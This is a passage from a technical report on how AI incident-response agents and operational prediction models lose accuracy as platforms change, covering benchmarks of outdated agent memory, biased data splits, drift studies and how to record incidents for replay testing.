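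Reading the documentation also helps only if it contains the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent searched it, but success barely changed. Even when the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction increased model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and input text by 40%.

Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much when the documentation was incomplete. It took 10.6 model calls per task there, compared with 3.1 for an agent with valid experience. The agents still tried the old usage first, so the service briefly held a wrong entry. That is a minor problem in a calendar, but it might be a serious one if the first attempt is a restart.

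Returning the stored object automatically was cheaper but less reliable. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object that showed the wrong state and did not try again. Services could also reject fields they do not recognise, which would turn a silent change into an error. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a benchmark in which agents recovered 37% less often from implicit failures than from explicit errors.

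Agents copied good habits as readily as bad calls. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that ended by reading back the result, 84% of agents read back in the final task and 88% succeeded. After their own earlier task, 30% read back and 46% succeeded. When the hand-written version left out the checking step, 58% succeeded. A tester who writes tidy examples for an agent's memory may therefore greatly underestimate the problem the agent's own records would cause. By these figures, the measured drop in success would be 11 percentage points instead of 54.

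### Repeated changes over many tasks

A deployed agent handles many tasks and encounters more than one change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReScopeBench, a benchmark for this situation with 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications and 26 unannounced changes. Each application has a sequence of 16, 24 or 32 tasks. Each change makes part of what the agent has learned wrong and leaves the rest valid.

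Two of the applications resemble on-call work. In one, the agent publishes services on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines. Before the ninth task, some areas move to different machines, and before the seventeenth, the rules for releasing software change. In the other, the agent has to get an outside provider to accept failed requests without duplicating their effects. Halfway through, the right recovery settings change for timeouts, rate limits and two other kinds of failure, but the retry action stays the same.

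The agent has a limited budget for tool calls, so it cannot rediscover everything each time. Unlike the services in *Experience Rot*, these applications can return an error when the agent uses an outdated value. In one filesystem task, for example, GPT-5.5 sent a file to a directory that was no longer valid and received a message that the request did not match current policy. It saved a warning, looked up the new directory two tasks later and corrected its notes. It then used the corrected entry for five more deliveries without checking the directory again.

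Each of 20 models went through every sequence twice, once keeping its memory, skills and searchable history between tasks and once with all of these cleared. Huang and colleagues report seven measures, each from 0 to 100:

- Baseline performance is the average task score with experience cleared between tasks.
- Experience-enabled performance is the average task score with experience retained.
- Drift-onset performance is the with-experience score on the first task that each change affects.
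- Structural coverage is how much of the current organisation of the application, such as where things are, the agent's files record correctly.
- Rule coverage is the same for the rules that govern decisions.
- Update coverage is the share of new or changed facts that the files record correctly after the first affected task.
- Recovery timeliness measures how soon the files contain all the updates together with everything they had right before that is still valid.

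If L is the number of tasks from the first affected one until the next change or the end of the sequence, and τ is the task in that stretch after which the files are first complete, then

recovery timeliness = 100 × (L − τ + 1) / L

If eight tasks follow a change and the files are complete after the third, the score is 100 × 6/8 = 75. Files that are never complete score zero.

All 20 models scored higher with experience than without it, but even leading models scored much lower than their with-experience average on the tasks where a change first took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 24.84 without experience and 73.97 with it, but only 39.10 on those tasks. Gemini-4-Argon, the best model overall, scored 25.86, 81.12 and 50.37 respectively.

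GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 24.84 covers all tasks, while its 39.10 covers only the first affected ones, which may be easier or harder. The 14-point gap therefore doesn't show how much its outdated experience still helped at the moment of change. A comparison on the same tasks gives a better idea of the damage. When a change moved resources or altered their identifiers, the average advantage of keeping experience fell by 36 points from the task before the change to the first affected task, but returned to its old level by the fourth. When a change altered which tools could complete an operation, the advantage fell by 37 points and was still 9 points below its old level on the fourth affected task.

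The agents' files also lagged behind. After the first affected task, no model had recorded more than 37.63% of the needed updates. GPT-6 Astra had recorded 29.37% at that point but had the second-best recovery timeliness, 74.12, so a slow start did not always mean a slow recovery. A low first score also does not necessarily mean that an agent failed to notice outdated experience, because one task may reveal only some of the new facts, and update coverage includes facts the agent had never learned in their old form.

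Huang and colleagues tested this in 487 cases where the agent's files had correctly recorded every fact that later changed. The files contained 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth, so the agents had still not corrected about a third of the outdated facts. Over the same tasks, the files kept between 88% and 91% of the facts that were still valid.

Of the completed updates that the researchers could follow for two more tasks, about 10% became incomplete again. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote new directory identifiers into its memory file while the old ones remained in a skill, so its instructions contradicted each other. An on-call agent with a memory file, runbooks and an index of old incidents could easily end up with the same kind of contradiction.

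Agents can also check too much and run out of budget, which in a real incident is usually time. In one task, four agents had everything they needed in their files and a budget of 17 units. Each correction used 2 units and each lookup used 5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 trusted their notes and made all four corrections. GPT-5.4 made three lookups and had enough left for only one correction. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro looked up the one record flagged with a warning in its notes and still made all four corrections.

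Programs scored the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, scored the saved files. GPT-6.1 Sol, also under test, agreed with about 99% of its decisions. This suggests the scoring was consistent, though two models from one company could share a bias. Each model made only one run per sequence and condition, so small differences between models mean little.

### Other benchmarks of change

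*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a succession of new versions to existing agent tasks. (A different Xu wrote *Experience Rot*.) In its command-line tasks, each goal stays fixed while paths, permissions, interfaces or software packages change. Across eight models, agents solved 43.6% of individual versions but solved every version of a task in only 21.5% of cases.

That gap is weaker evidence about drift than it looks, because solving four or five versions in a row would be harder than solving one even if nothing had changed, and there was no control group of repeated, unchanged tasks. The command-line agent also had no lasting memory in its basic form, so these failures cannot come from stored experience.

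*EvoArena* also introduces EvoMem, a memory that records the old content, the new content, the reason and the evidence for each revision. This would suit platforms where engineers roll back releases, since an old lesson can become right again. Adding EvoMem raised success on individual command-line versions by 2.4 percentage points and on whole series of versions by 6.1. But the agent had no memory before, so the gain may come from having a memory at all rather than from the record of revisions. For an agent that already had a memory, the average gain on a set of questions about users' changing preferences was under 2 points.

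Agents can also perform worse when nothing they know has become false. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) only added tools, skills or specialist agents, and left the existing ones unchanged. Agents sometimes failed tasks that they had solved with a smaller selection. The worst relative loss in one summary was 34.7%, for OpenAI's Codex when the pool of specialist agents grew. Codex passed only about 5% of that set of 63 tasks to begin with, so a few failures could account for much of the figure. In another set of tasks, Ke and colleagues found that when an agent failed a task it had solved before, it had often stopped calling a specialist that the task required, which may explain the failure. A lower success rate after a platform change is therefore not enough to show that experience is out of date. A study also has to test agents without that experience on the changed platform.

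*Experience Rot*, by Xu and colleagues, describes several benchmarks with mixed results on whether memory helps agents when their environment changes. MCPEvol-Bench altered 123 real servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Agents succeeded less often after the changes, but adding a memory, planning or reflection module reduced the drop. In ProEvolve, records from earlier versions of an environment let agents make fewer tool calls but did not raise their success rate, and in several settings lowered it. In SKILL.nb, agents that relied on remembered workflows scored 11–14 points lower when a web interface changed but the tasks stayed the same.

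They also describe an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited a constraint that was later replaced. When agents could check only two of six items, they rarely checked the source of the outdated constraint. When they could check four, they did so 88.7% of the time. The agents in that experiment were willing to verify old information, but gave the outdated item low priority when checks were scarce. Two other related benchmarks are STALE, which tests whether models recognise that a stored memory is no longer valid, and AgingBench, which, according to Huang and colleagues, tests how an agent's memory degrades and how well the agent revises it.

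### How much change makes experience a liability

Experience raised scores in ReScopeBench, but in *Experience Rot* it lowered them after a change. Both results can be right, because the value of experience depends on how often a silent change affects a task and how well the agent would have done without experience.

Let p be the share of tasks that use something a silent change has altered since the agent learned it. With the incomplete-documentation figures from *Experience Rot*, an agent with experience succeeds in 100% of unaffected tasks and 23% of affected ones, so its overall success rate is

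(1 − p) × 1.00 + p × 0.23 = 1 − 0.77p

An agent without experience succeeds in 63% of tasks. Keeping the experience pays as long as

1 − 0.77p > 0.63

p < 0.37 / 0.77 ≈ 48%

Let V be the success rate with valid experience, O the rate with out-of-date experience, and N the rate with none. If O is below N, experience helps only when p, the share of it that is out of date, is below the break-even value of (V − N) / (V − O). If O is above N, experience helps at any value of p.

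| Setting in *Experience Rot* | N | V | O | Experience pays while p is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Incomplete documentation | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 48% |
| Complete documentation, number changed its meaning | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 21% |
| Complete documentation, fields or values changed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26–0.49 | 0% |
| Task needs information from a memory file | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.72 | No limit |

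When agents always succeed without experience, experience cannot raise the success rate and lowers it after any silent change, though it may still save time. When an agent can hardly do a task without its notes, even out-of-date notes are much better than none, because they still contain names or facts that the task requires. ReScopeBench resembles this second case, since its budgets prevent agents from rediscovering everything and most models score below 26 without experience.

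The 48% is an average over six models whose results differed considerably. The same calculation with each model's own figures gives 25% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 58% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. It gives zero for Qwen3.8-Flash, because that model succeeded every time without experience, even with incomplete documentation. Qwen's success rate with out-of-date experience was still 93%, though, so its loss was small.

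The value of p depends partly on how fast someone corrects the agent's experience. Suppose a tool changes silently once every 100 tasks, and the agent keeps using it the old way for k tasks until a person or the agent itself corrects the notes. Then p is k/100. When the documentation is incomplete, the experience does more good than harm if the correction comes within 48 tasks. When the documentation is complete and the change is in what a number means, the correction has to come within 20 tasks.

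If the company knows which tasks a change affects, it can do better by removing the experience for only those tasks than by keeping or removing all of it. If 30% of tasks are affected and the documentation is incomplete, keeping all the experience gives a success rate of 77%, and removing all of it gives 63%. Removing it only for the affected tasks gives 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.63, or about 89%. The company can find those tasks with a list of what each learned response assumes, like the one for the checkout agent.

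These percentages may not hold for on-call work. *Experience Rot* uses toy services with one altered detail each, and most of its models are smaller than the leading ones. ReScopeBench includes leading models and more realistic applications, but its agents carry out requests with known correct results. None of these experiments used real incidents, in which the agent must infer a cause from noisy telemetry before acting.

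They also kept the experience in the conversation, in files or in searchable records, where an agent or an engineer can edit it. Experience in a model's weights may be harder to correct. Xu and colleagues cite studies of code generation in which models kept using outdated programming interfaces and researchers struggled to update the models' knowledge of changed functions.

The calculation also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose instead that an on-call agent without experience passes the incidents it cannot solve to an engineer, and each of these has a weight of 1, while a mistaken restart by an agent with out-of-date experience has a weight of 3. The break-even condition becomes 3 × 0.77p = 0.37, and the limit falls from 48% to 16%.

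## How performance falls over time in operational data and deployed systems

The experiments on whether agents notice outdated experience deliberately changed a few things, but in a real company's records many things change at once, and most of the changes go unrecorded. Researchers have measured how performance falls over time on such records, mainly for conventional statistical models that predict failures, flag anomalies or forecast load. There is much less evidence about language models that diagnose incidents, and the way the test data was chosen may have raised the score in one prominent result.

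### Why a random split flatters a model

Researchers test a model on data held back from training. In a random split, they draw the held-back cases from the whole period the data covers. In a time-ordered test, they train on data from before a certain date and test on data from after it.

Suppose the online shop had 20 different faults in 2025. Each caused four incidents within a few weeks, after which the developers fixed it. Suppose also that the checkout agent names the right cause in 90% of incidents when the same fault is already in its records, and in 30% when it is not. Its score then depends on how the tester uses the 80 incidents:

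- If the tester holds back 20 at random, about 99% of them have at least one incident from the same burst in the training data. The agent scores 89%.
- If the tester holds back the last three months, and no burst straddles the boundary, the agent has never seen any of the five faults. It scores 30%.
- If the tester goes through the whole year in order and lets the agent learn from each incident before the next, the first incident in each burst is new and the other three are familiar. The agent scores 75%.

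The agent could never achieve the 89% in service, because that score depends on records of incidents that had not happened yet. How often the shop updates the agent determines which of the other two scores is more realistic. Even the 75% assumes that somebody confirms each cause before the fault recurs. If confirmation comes only after the second incident in a burst, the score falls to 60%. Each test should therefore give the agent only the causes that engineers had confirmed by the time the incident began.

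*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on two public datasets. The first covers about 670,000 jobs that ran on 12,000 Google machines over 29 days in May 2011, and the task is to predict from a job's settings and first five minutes whether it will fail. The second contains daily health readings from 41,000 hard disks at the storage company Backblaze in 2015, and the task is to predict whether a disk will develop a sector error in the coming week.

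Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, the averages were:

| Data | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google job failures | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Backblaze disk errors | 0.99 | 0.91 |

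On the Google data, the model caught far fewer failures in the time-ordered test, even though the drop in its score looks small. The proportions that Lyu and colleagues report for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) imply that it caught about 74% of failing jobs in the random test and 55% in the time-ordered one. They also ran a test like the third one in the shop example, retraining before each test case on everything that had finished by then. The scores were generally lower than with the random split and higher than with the single cut-off date.

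To see whether a random or a time-ordered split gave the more trustworthy estimate, they set aside the second half of each dataset as the future and split only the first half. On the disk data, a tuned random forest scored 0.986 in the random test and 0.923 on the future data. With a time-ordered split, it scored 0.934 in the test and 0.927 on the future data. The choice of split hardly affected how well the model performed on future data, but the random split gave too high an estimate to the people who would have to decide whether to deploy it.

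Part of the advantage of a random split comes from repeated cases. The Backblaze data contains about 170 usable records per disk, so a random split almost certainly puts later records of a disk in the training set and earlier records of the same disk in the test set. Another part comes from the model learning the future failure rate in training. The share of disk records followed by a sector error fell from 0.19% in the first month of 2015 to 0.02% in the last.

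AUC doesn't register what such a fall does to calibration. Take a model that was well calibrated in January and gives a disk a 50% chance of an error, which is odds of 1 to 1. If failing disks look the same in December but are about a tenth as common, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by

(0.0002 / 0.9998) / (0.0019 / 0.9981) ≈ 0.105

and the correct probability is 0.105 / 1.105, or about 9.5%. The model still ranks the disks in the same order, so its AUC stays the same while its stated 50% is wrong by 40 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues did not measure calibration. They trained on samples with one failure for every ten healthy cases, which would have made the raw probabilities too high from the start.

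Random splits were common but not universal. Lyu and colleagues list 11 earlier studies that used supervised models. Three split the data at random, seven split it by time, and one did not make its method clear. Seven of the 11 trained a model once and never updated it.

### Conventional models on operational data

Lyu and colleagues then looked for drift from one period to the next. They trained a model on each day of the Google data, tested it on the following day, and compared its error rate with the rate within the training day. The difference was statistically significant for 17 to 19 of the 27 pairs of days, depending on the type of model. On the disk data, where they compared months instead of days, the difference was significant for all 11 pairs with a single decision tree and for four to six pairs with the other models.

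These counts probably overstate the drift. The within-day error rate came from cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after training it on the other nine tenths, including later jobs. This gives the within-day rate some of the advantage of a random split. Also, with more than 20,000 jobs a day, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

Comparing an old model with an updated one on the same days avoids both problems. Lyu and colleagues trained a tuned decision tree on the first 14 days of the Google data, then kept one copy unchanged and retrained another every day on the latest 14 days. Both had an AUC of 0.90 on the second day of testing. Twelve days later, the unchanged copy had fallen to 0.83, while the retrained one was still at 0.90. However, the decision tree was an unusually favourable case for retraining. With the original settings, retraining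 raised its AUC by an average of 0.04 over the whole test period, compared with 0.01 for a support vector machine. The differences were also smaller on the disk data.

Both the failure rates and the relationships between variables shifted. In the disk data, the correlation between newly reallocated sectors (damaged areas that a disk has replaced with spare ones) and later errors grew from moderate to strong during the year. That suggests P(y|x) changed, though a changing failure rate can also alter a correlation. In the Google data, the correlation between a job's scheduling class and the processor capacity it requested moved from very weak to moderate and back within weeks. A later study by Lyu and three co-authors, *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023), compares ways of keeping such models current.

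Unlike these models, which learned from labelled failures, anomaly detectors often work without labels. They learn what normal behaviour looks like, so a change in normal behaviour can set off false alarms. In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2023) tested several detectors on two datasets. The first has 67 series of hourly traffic to Yahoo services, each lasting 31 to 61 days. The second has 17 series of server metrics from Amazon's cloud, taken every five minutes for 5 to 17 days. They trained each detector on the first half of a series and tested it on the second.

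They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of real anomalies that set off an alarm) as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector that gained most from retraining was a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. Including old data in the retraining reduced the gain on both datasets. On the Yahoo data, the detector's F1 was 0.37 without updates, 0.42 with weekly retraining on all data so far, and 0.46 with weekly retraining on only the most recent data. On the Amazon data, with daily retraining, the corresponding scores were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.37.

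Retraining did not help every method. The score of a simpler detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in the signal, fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on the Yahoo data when it was retrained without the older data. Perhaps it needed a longer stretch of data more than a recent one.

Shortening the test series can lower a detector's score in a way that looks like drift. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues had to cut their test data into shorter pieces to retrain every week or day. One detector's F1 then fell from 0.82 to 0.05 on the Amazon data and from 0.57 to 0.14 on the Yahoo data because it needed a longer series, although the model and the measurements were unchanged. A tester who had used one long series last year and daily pieces this year might have reported the drop as drift.

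The 2021 and 2023 studies both used public datasets and are now mainly of historical interest. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the Dutch bank ING uses in its own operations. The study covers forecasts of processor and memory use on eight machines from February to November 2023. For each of the 16 series, the researchers trained a model on eight weeks of data, tuned it on the next two, and then used it to forecast two weeks ahead for the rest of the period without updating it.

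For most series the error stayed roughly constant, but the memory forecasts gradually got worse on five of the eight machines. On others the error jumped for a few weeks. The processor forecast for one machine became much worse early on, then recovered without retraining because the machine's behaviour returned to something like what the model had learned. An old model can become accurate again in this way, which is one reason to keep it. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) examines ways of choosing among earlier versions instead of discarding them.

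The error measure used at ING also makes it hard to put a size on the decline. It divides the forecast's average error by the average change from one hour to the next:

scaled error = average |actual − forecast| / average |actual − previous actual|

Suppose a forecast of memory use is off by 4 percentage points on average. If memory use changes by 2 points an hour, the scaled error is 4 divided by 2, or 2. If memory use becomes steadier and changes by only 1 point an hour, the scaled error doubles to 4, even though the forecast is still off by 4 points. A curve of scaled error can therefore rise because memory use has become steadier or because the forecast has gotten worse.

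For the studies that give figures, the table compares models that nobody updated with retrained ones on the same later data:

| Data | Measure | Never updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Google jobs, tuned decision tree, last day | AUC | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Yahoo traffic, neural network | F1 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Amazon server metrics, neural network | F1 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The rows show the best cases for retraining, and other models gained less or nothing. At ING, monthly retraining and retraining after a drift alarm gave similar errors for most series, but the bank's study has no table comparing either approach with never retraining.

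All these models learn a relationship between numbers, which retraining replaces automatically. An on-call agent also has runbooks, notes and permissions, which retraining would not change. The results therefore support the view that operational data drifts within weeks, but they cannot be used to estimate how much an agent's performance would fall.

### Language models on real incidents

Chen and colleagues, whose year of incidents from Microsoft's email service provided the figures on how often faults recur, used the same 653 incidents to test RCACopilot, a system that predicts the category of an incident's root cause. It works in four steps:

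1. An alert starts a procedure that engineers have written for that type of alert. The procedure collects logs, error traces and metrics.
2. A language model, GPT-4 in the main version, condenses this material to about 120–140 words.
3. A search finds the five most similar past incidents, each from a different category.
4. GPT-4 picks the one most likely to have the same root cause, or answers that the incident is of an unseen kind and makes up a new category. It also explains its choice, but gives no probability.

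RCACopilot chose the right category for 76.6% of the test incidents. GPT-4 without any past incidents was right for 2.6%, as one would expect when the categories are a team's own labels, such as "HubPortExhaustion". RCACopilot scored only 0.533 on a measure that gives every category equal weight, so it did much better on common causes than on unusual ones.

Chen and colleagues trained on 75% of the incidents and tested on 25%, but do not state whether they split them by date. It matters a great deal for this system, because the search favours incidents that are close in time. The full formula for the similarity of incidents a and b is

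similarity(a, b) = 1 / (1 + distance(a, b)) × e^(−0.3 |T(a) − T(b)|)

where the distance compares the texts and T is the date. The vertical bars mean that an incident three days *after* the one being diagnosed counts as much as one three days before it. With a random split, the search could pick out later incidents from the same burst, and nearly all recurring faults in this dataset came back within 20 days.

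A strict time-ordered test would have been much harder. If T is in days and the records stop at the cut-off date, an incident from 20 days before that date gets e^(−6), or about 1/400, of the weight of an equally similar one from the cut-off date. This ratio stays the same however late the new incident occurs. Nearly all five examples would therefore come from the last few days or weeks of training data, and a score of 76.6% on the following months would be surprising.

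About a quarter of the incidents had new causes, which is another reason for caution about RCACopilot's score. A system that went through the year in order, recognised every known category and never named a new one correctly would score 75%. RCACopilot scored slightly more. This is possible in a time-ordered test, because new categories are probably concentrated early in the year and the system can sometimes invent a suitable name. But until someone repeats the test in date order, the score should not be read as an estimate of how well RCACopilot would do on next year's incidents.

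The weight of 0.3 came from trying several values and keeping the one with the best score. Anyone repeating the test should choose the weight using only the earlier incidents. The best weight could change, since it depends on how quickly the company fixes its faults.

There is even less evidence on agents that store incidents in their weights. Chen and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model is hard to keep up to date and will produce more invented answers over time, but they did not test this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their training incidents, and it scored only 0.103 on test incidents from the same year, which is too low to be of much use for measuring a decline. No published study appears to have fine-tuned an agent on incidents and then followed it through later platform changes.

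### Material newer than the training data

Programming offers some indirect evidence, because software libraries have dated versions and a program can check whether code works. *RustEvo²* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 588 changes to Rust's standard libraries and 15 other Rust packages. Language models solved 56.1% of the tasks involving interfaces from before their training data ended and 32.5% of those involving newer interfaces.

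The type of change also mattered. The models solved 65.8% of tasks involving newly stable interfaces, but only 38.0% of tasks where a function looked the same but behaved differently. An on-call agent faces a similar problem after a silent change, because the old call still looks correct. Giving the models current documentation improved their results on newer interfaces by 13.5% on average, but those results would still be worse than on older interfaces.

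Newer interfaces may also be harder or have fewer published examples, so their age may not explain the whole gap. A stronger test would compare models whose training ended at different times, so that the same interface, with the same difficulty, would be old for one model and new for another. The models tested in *RustEvo²* are well behind those of late 2026, so the gap between old and new interfaces is more informative than the success rates.

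The results also concern what a model learned before deployment. An on-call agent's model and its incident records can become outdated independently. A company that replaces the model every few months may reduce the problem of outdated training while leaving the agent with old incident records.

### Experience from deployed systems

Most published evidence on deployed agents is testimony. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, RCACopilot's diagnostic data collection had been running at Microsoft for over four years and was used by more than 30 teams. Its cause prediction had been running for several months in the email team. They report that most engineers who gave feedback were satisfied and that the system saves a significant amount of time. This is evidence that people find the system worth using, but they give no monthly accuracy figures, and engineers could be pleased with the data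 collection even if the predictions got worse.

An agent can also get worse while its experience and the company's platform stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

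The other two faults began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a code change triggered a compiler bug that interfered with how the model selected its next word. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made user reports hard to interpret.

During the routing fault, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. Later requests in the same conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users reported, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

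Anthropic measured the percentage of requests affected, but a company would also need to know how many more of its incidents the agent got wrong. The model's name had not changed, so a run of bad diagnoses in late August could easily have looked like platform drift to anyone running an on-call agent, especially if the company had released something of its own that week.

### What else changes with the calendar

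Accuracy can also fall from one quarter to the next because the incidents get harder. Suppose the checkout agent consistently diagnoses 90% of routine incidents and 50% of difficult ones correctly. If 70% of incidents are routine, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78%. If the developers then fix routine faults and the routine share drops to 40%, its accuracy is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%. Overall accuracy has fallen by 12 percentage points, although the agent is no worse at diagnosing either type of incident.

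The end of a record is biased because some outcomes are not yet known. Lyu and colleagues removed the last day of the Google data because its failure rate was much higher than on other days. They had already excluded jobs that were unfinished when the data stopped, and failed jobs tended to end sooner than successful ones. Incident data are probably biased in the opposite direction. If a tester uses only incidents with a confirmed cause, the most recent ones will be those that engineers explained quickly, so the agent may appear to improve in the last few weeks.

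Labels change too. In one test incident, RCACopilot labeled the cause "I/O Bottleneck", and the engineers later called it "DiskFull". The explanation was close to the truth, but a program that compares only the names would count it as a mistake. If a team renames or splits its categories, an agent that learned the old names will lose points on every affected incident. Anomaly labels are also uncertain. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues cite a finding that some people mark an anomaly at the moment an incident occurred, even when the measurements just before and after it look identical.

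Studies can exclude some of the largest platform changes from their comparisons. Backblaze had published disk data for 2013 to 2019, but Lyu and colleagues used only 2015 because the 2013 and 2014 data lacked some of the readings they needed and later data had a different set. It was reasonable to choose a period with consistent telemetry, but a deployed model would have had to handle the change.

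## Recording an incident so that it can be replayed

To find out whether an agent has drifted, a company needs to run it again on old incidents. Much of the material needed for this replay is soon lost or changed. Monitoring systems delete telemetry after a set period, engineers edit tickets, and the agent rewrites its own memory. The company therefore has to save most of what a replay needs during the incident or soon afterwards.

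### Datadog's evaluation platform

Datadog sells monitoring software, and its agent, Bits Investigation, diagnoses incidents for customers. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* is the company's own account of how it tests the agent.

Early in development, the team made the agent start each investigation with the name of the service in the alert. This helped in a few internal test cases, but it also pulled in many irrelevant signals that interfered with other investigations. The team noticed only when the agent began missing causes across the company.

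The team tried two ways of catching such problems earlier. Testing each tool separately didn't work, because the agent could get correct data from several tools and still combine it into a wrong diagnosis. Rerunning investigations on live systems failed because the environments had changed, and once the telemetry expired there was nothing left to investigate.

Datadog then built an archive in which each record pairs the true cause, which the agent never sees, with a snapshot of the signals available when the problem occurred. If a container ran out of memory, for example, the snapshot preserves the queries that lead to the memory metrics, the container's logs and the deployment events. Datadog stores the structure of the signals and the relationships between them instead of the raw telemetry, and uses these to build a simulated environment in which it runs the agent.

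The early snapshots contained only signals tied to the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. Datadog now adds components that share a platform, team or monitor with those in the causal chain, or that have a similar name. Because nobody could recover expired telemetry, the team had to discard many early records and regenerate them with a wider scope. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of records by 35%.

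Barton doesn't say whether the 11% drop is relative or in percentage points. A pass rate of 80% would fall to about 71% if the drop is relative, and to 69% if it is in percentage points. The set of records changed at the same time, so noise may not explain the whole drop. Barton reports that the new evaluations predict how the agent behaves in production, but gives no figures. In an older parallel from software research, *Revisiting the Performance Evaluation of Automated Approaches* (2017) found that methods for retrieving duplicate bug reports looked better on reports from a short period than on all of a project's reports.

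Datadog still chooses its noise by starting from the true cause. A snapshot for a drift test must also include whatever an agent with out-of-date experience would look at. Suppose that in 2026 a reporting job fills the online shop's shared connection pool, and the snapshot covers only the job and the proxy. The checkout agent asks for the payment service's logs, as it learned to do in 2025, and gets nothing. It may then check the proxy and find the cause. In the real incident, the agent would have found many timeouts in the payment service's logs and restarted that service.

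### What to store

A replayable record needs the following:

- **Signals:** the alert, metrics, logs and traces, with the time each one describes and the time it became available.
- **Queries:** what the agent and the engineers asked, and the full responses, including empty ones.
- **Background:** signals from services that had nothing to do with the fault.
- **Topology:** which services depended on which, and which team owned each.
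- **Versions and recent changes:** software, settings and releases, including harmless releases that a responder might have suspected.
- **Tools:** their definitions, documentation and permissions on that day.
- **The agent:** its model version, instructions and memory just before the alert.
- **Actions:** everything that people or the agent did to the platform, and when.
- **The answer:** the verified cause, the repair and the evidence for both.

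The actions matter partly because they alter the telemetry. If someone restarted the payment service at 14:07, every later reading comes from a platform where that restart happened, so the record cannot show how the platform would have responded to a different repair.

Responders rarely write their actions down in one place. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google uses a language-processing system to piece these actions together from chat messages, incident notes and commands. Google also stores repairs precisely, and its tests count a proposed rollback as correct only if it names the right program and version.

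A record can be quite small. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into two demonstration applications, ran 12 diagnostic tools against each fault in advance and stored the responses. The average record held 599 responses and took up 3.46 MiB for an application with 11 services, and held 1,708 responses and took up 8.75 MiB for one with 41. The records are small partly because they store metrics only as alerts triggered by fixed thresholds, so an agent can't see the underlying curves.

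If the agent makes a query outside the stored set, it receives an error or an empty result. An empty result can mislead the agent, because it could mean either that the log contains no errors or that nobody saved the log. A tester should explicitly label data that wasn't saved and count how often the agent requests it. The count will probably rise as the agent gets new tools or habits that nobody anticipated.

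Wang and colleagues also store the evidence as a graph of facts that an investigation should establish, with alternative routes where more than one is acceptable. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the required evidence in 33.1% of cases on the smaller application and 29.4% on the larger. An agent that restarts the payment service out of habit would also be right without evidence, until the platform changed. Storing the evidence may let a tester detect the habit before it causes a wrong answer.

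### Who decides the true cause

Datadog's engineers wrote the first records by hand, which was too slow. Now, when a customer comments on an investigation, the agent uses the comment and its own findings to draft a description of the true cause and the queries for the snapshot. It can turn "it was slow" into a statement about the latency of a particular service. The rate of new records rose about tenfold, and automating the checks later cut validation time per record by more than 95% in one week. People review a draft only if its confidence scores fall below a threshold.

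If the agent's diagnosis is recorded as the correct answer unless a customer corrects it, the test can include the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the agent names the wrong cause in 20 of 100 incidents and customers correct 12 of them. The other 8 wrong diagnoses are then recorded as correct. If the same agent repeats all its diagnoses in a replay, it scores 88%, although only 80% are right. A perfect agent scores 92%, so the test shows a gap of 4 percentage points between the two agents when the real gap is 20.

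Checking only low-confidence drafts is especially risky in a study of calibration drift, because the concern is an agent that is confident and wrong. Datadog compared its causes with human reviewers' judgement in several studies, but Barton doesn't report an error rate.

Google grades its answers by their source. Bronze answers come from automatic rules, and gold ones from human experts. Silver answers come from programs whose confidence Google has calibrated against the gold set. Reviewers check incidents sampled from different groups so that the gold set is varied. Google also collects gold answers by showing on-call engineers a suggested description of the repair, which they accept, modify or reject. This method is quick, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is plausible but wrong. A company can estimate how often this happens by having another engineer diagnose a random sample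 of the incidents without seeing the suggestions.

### Rebuilding what was known at a given minute

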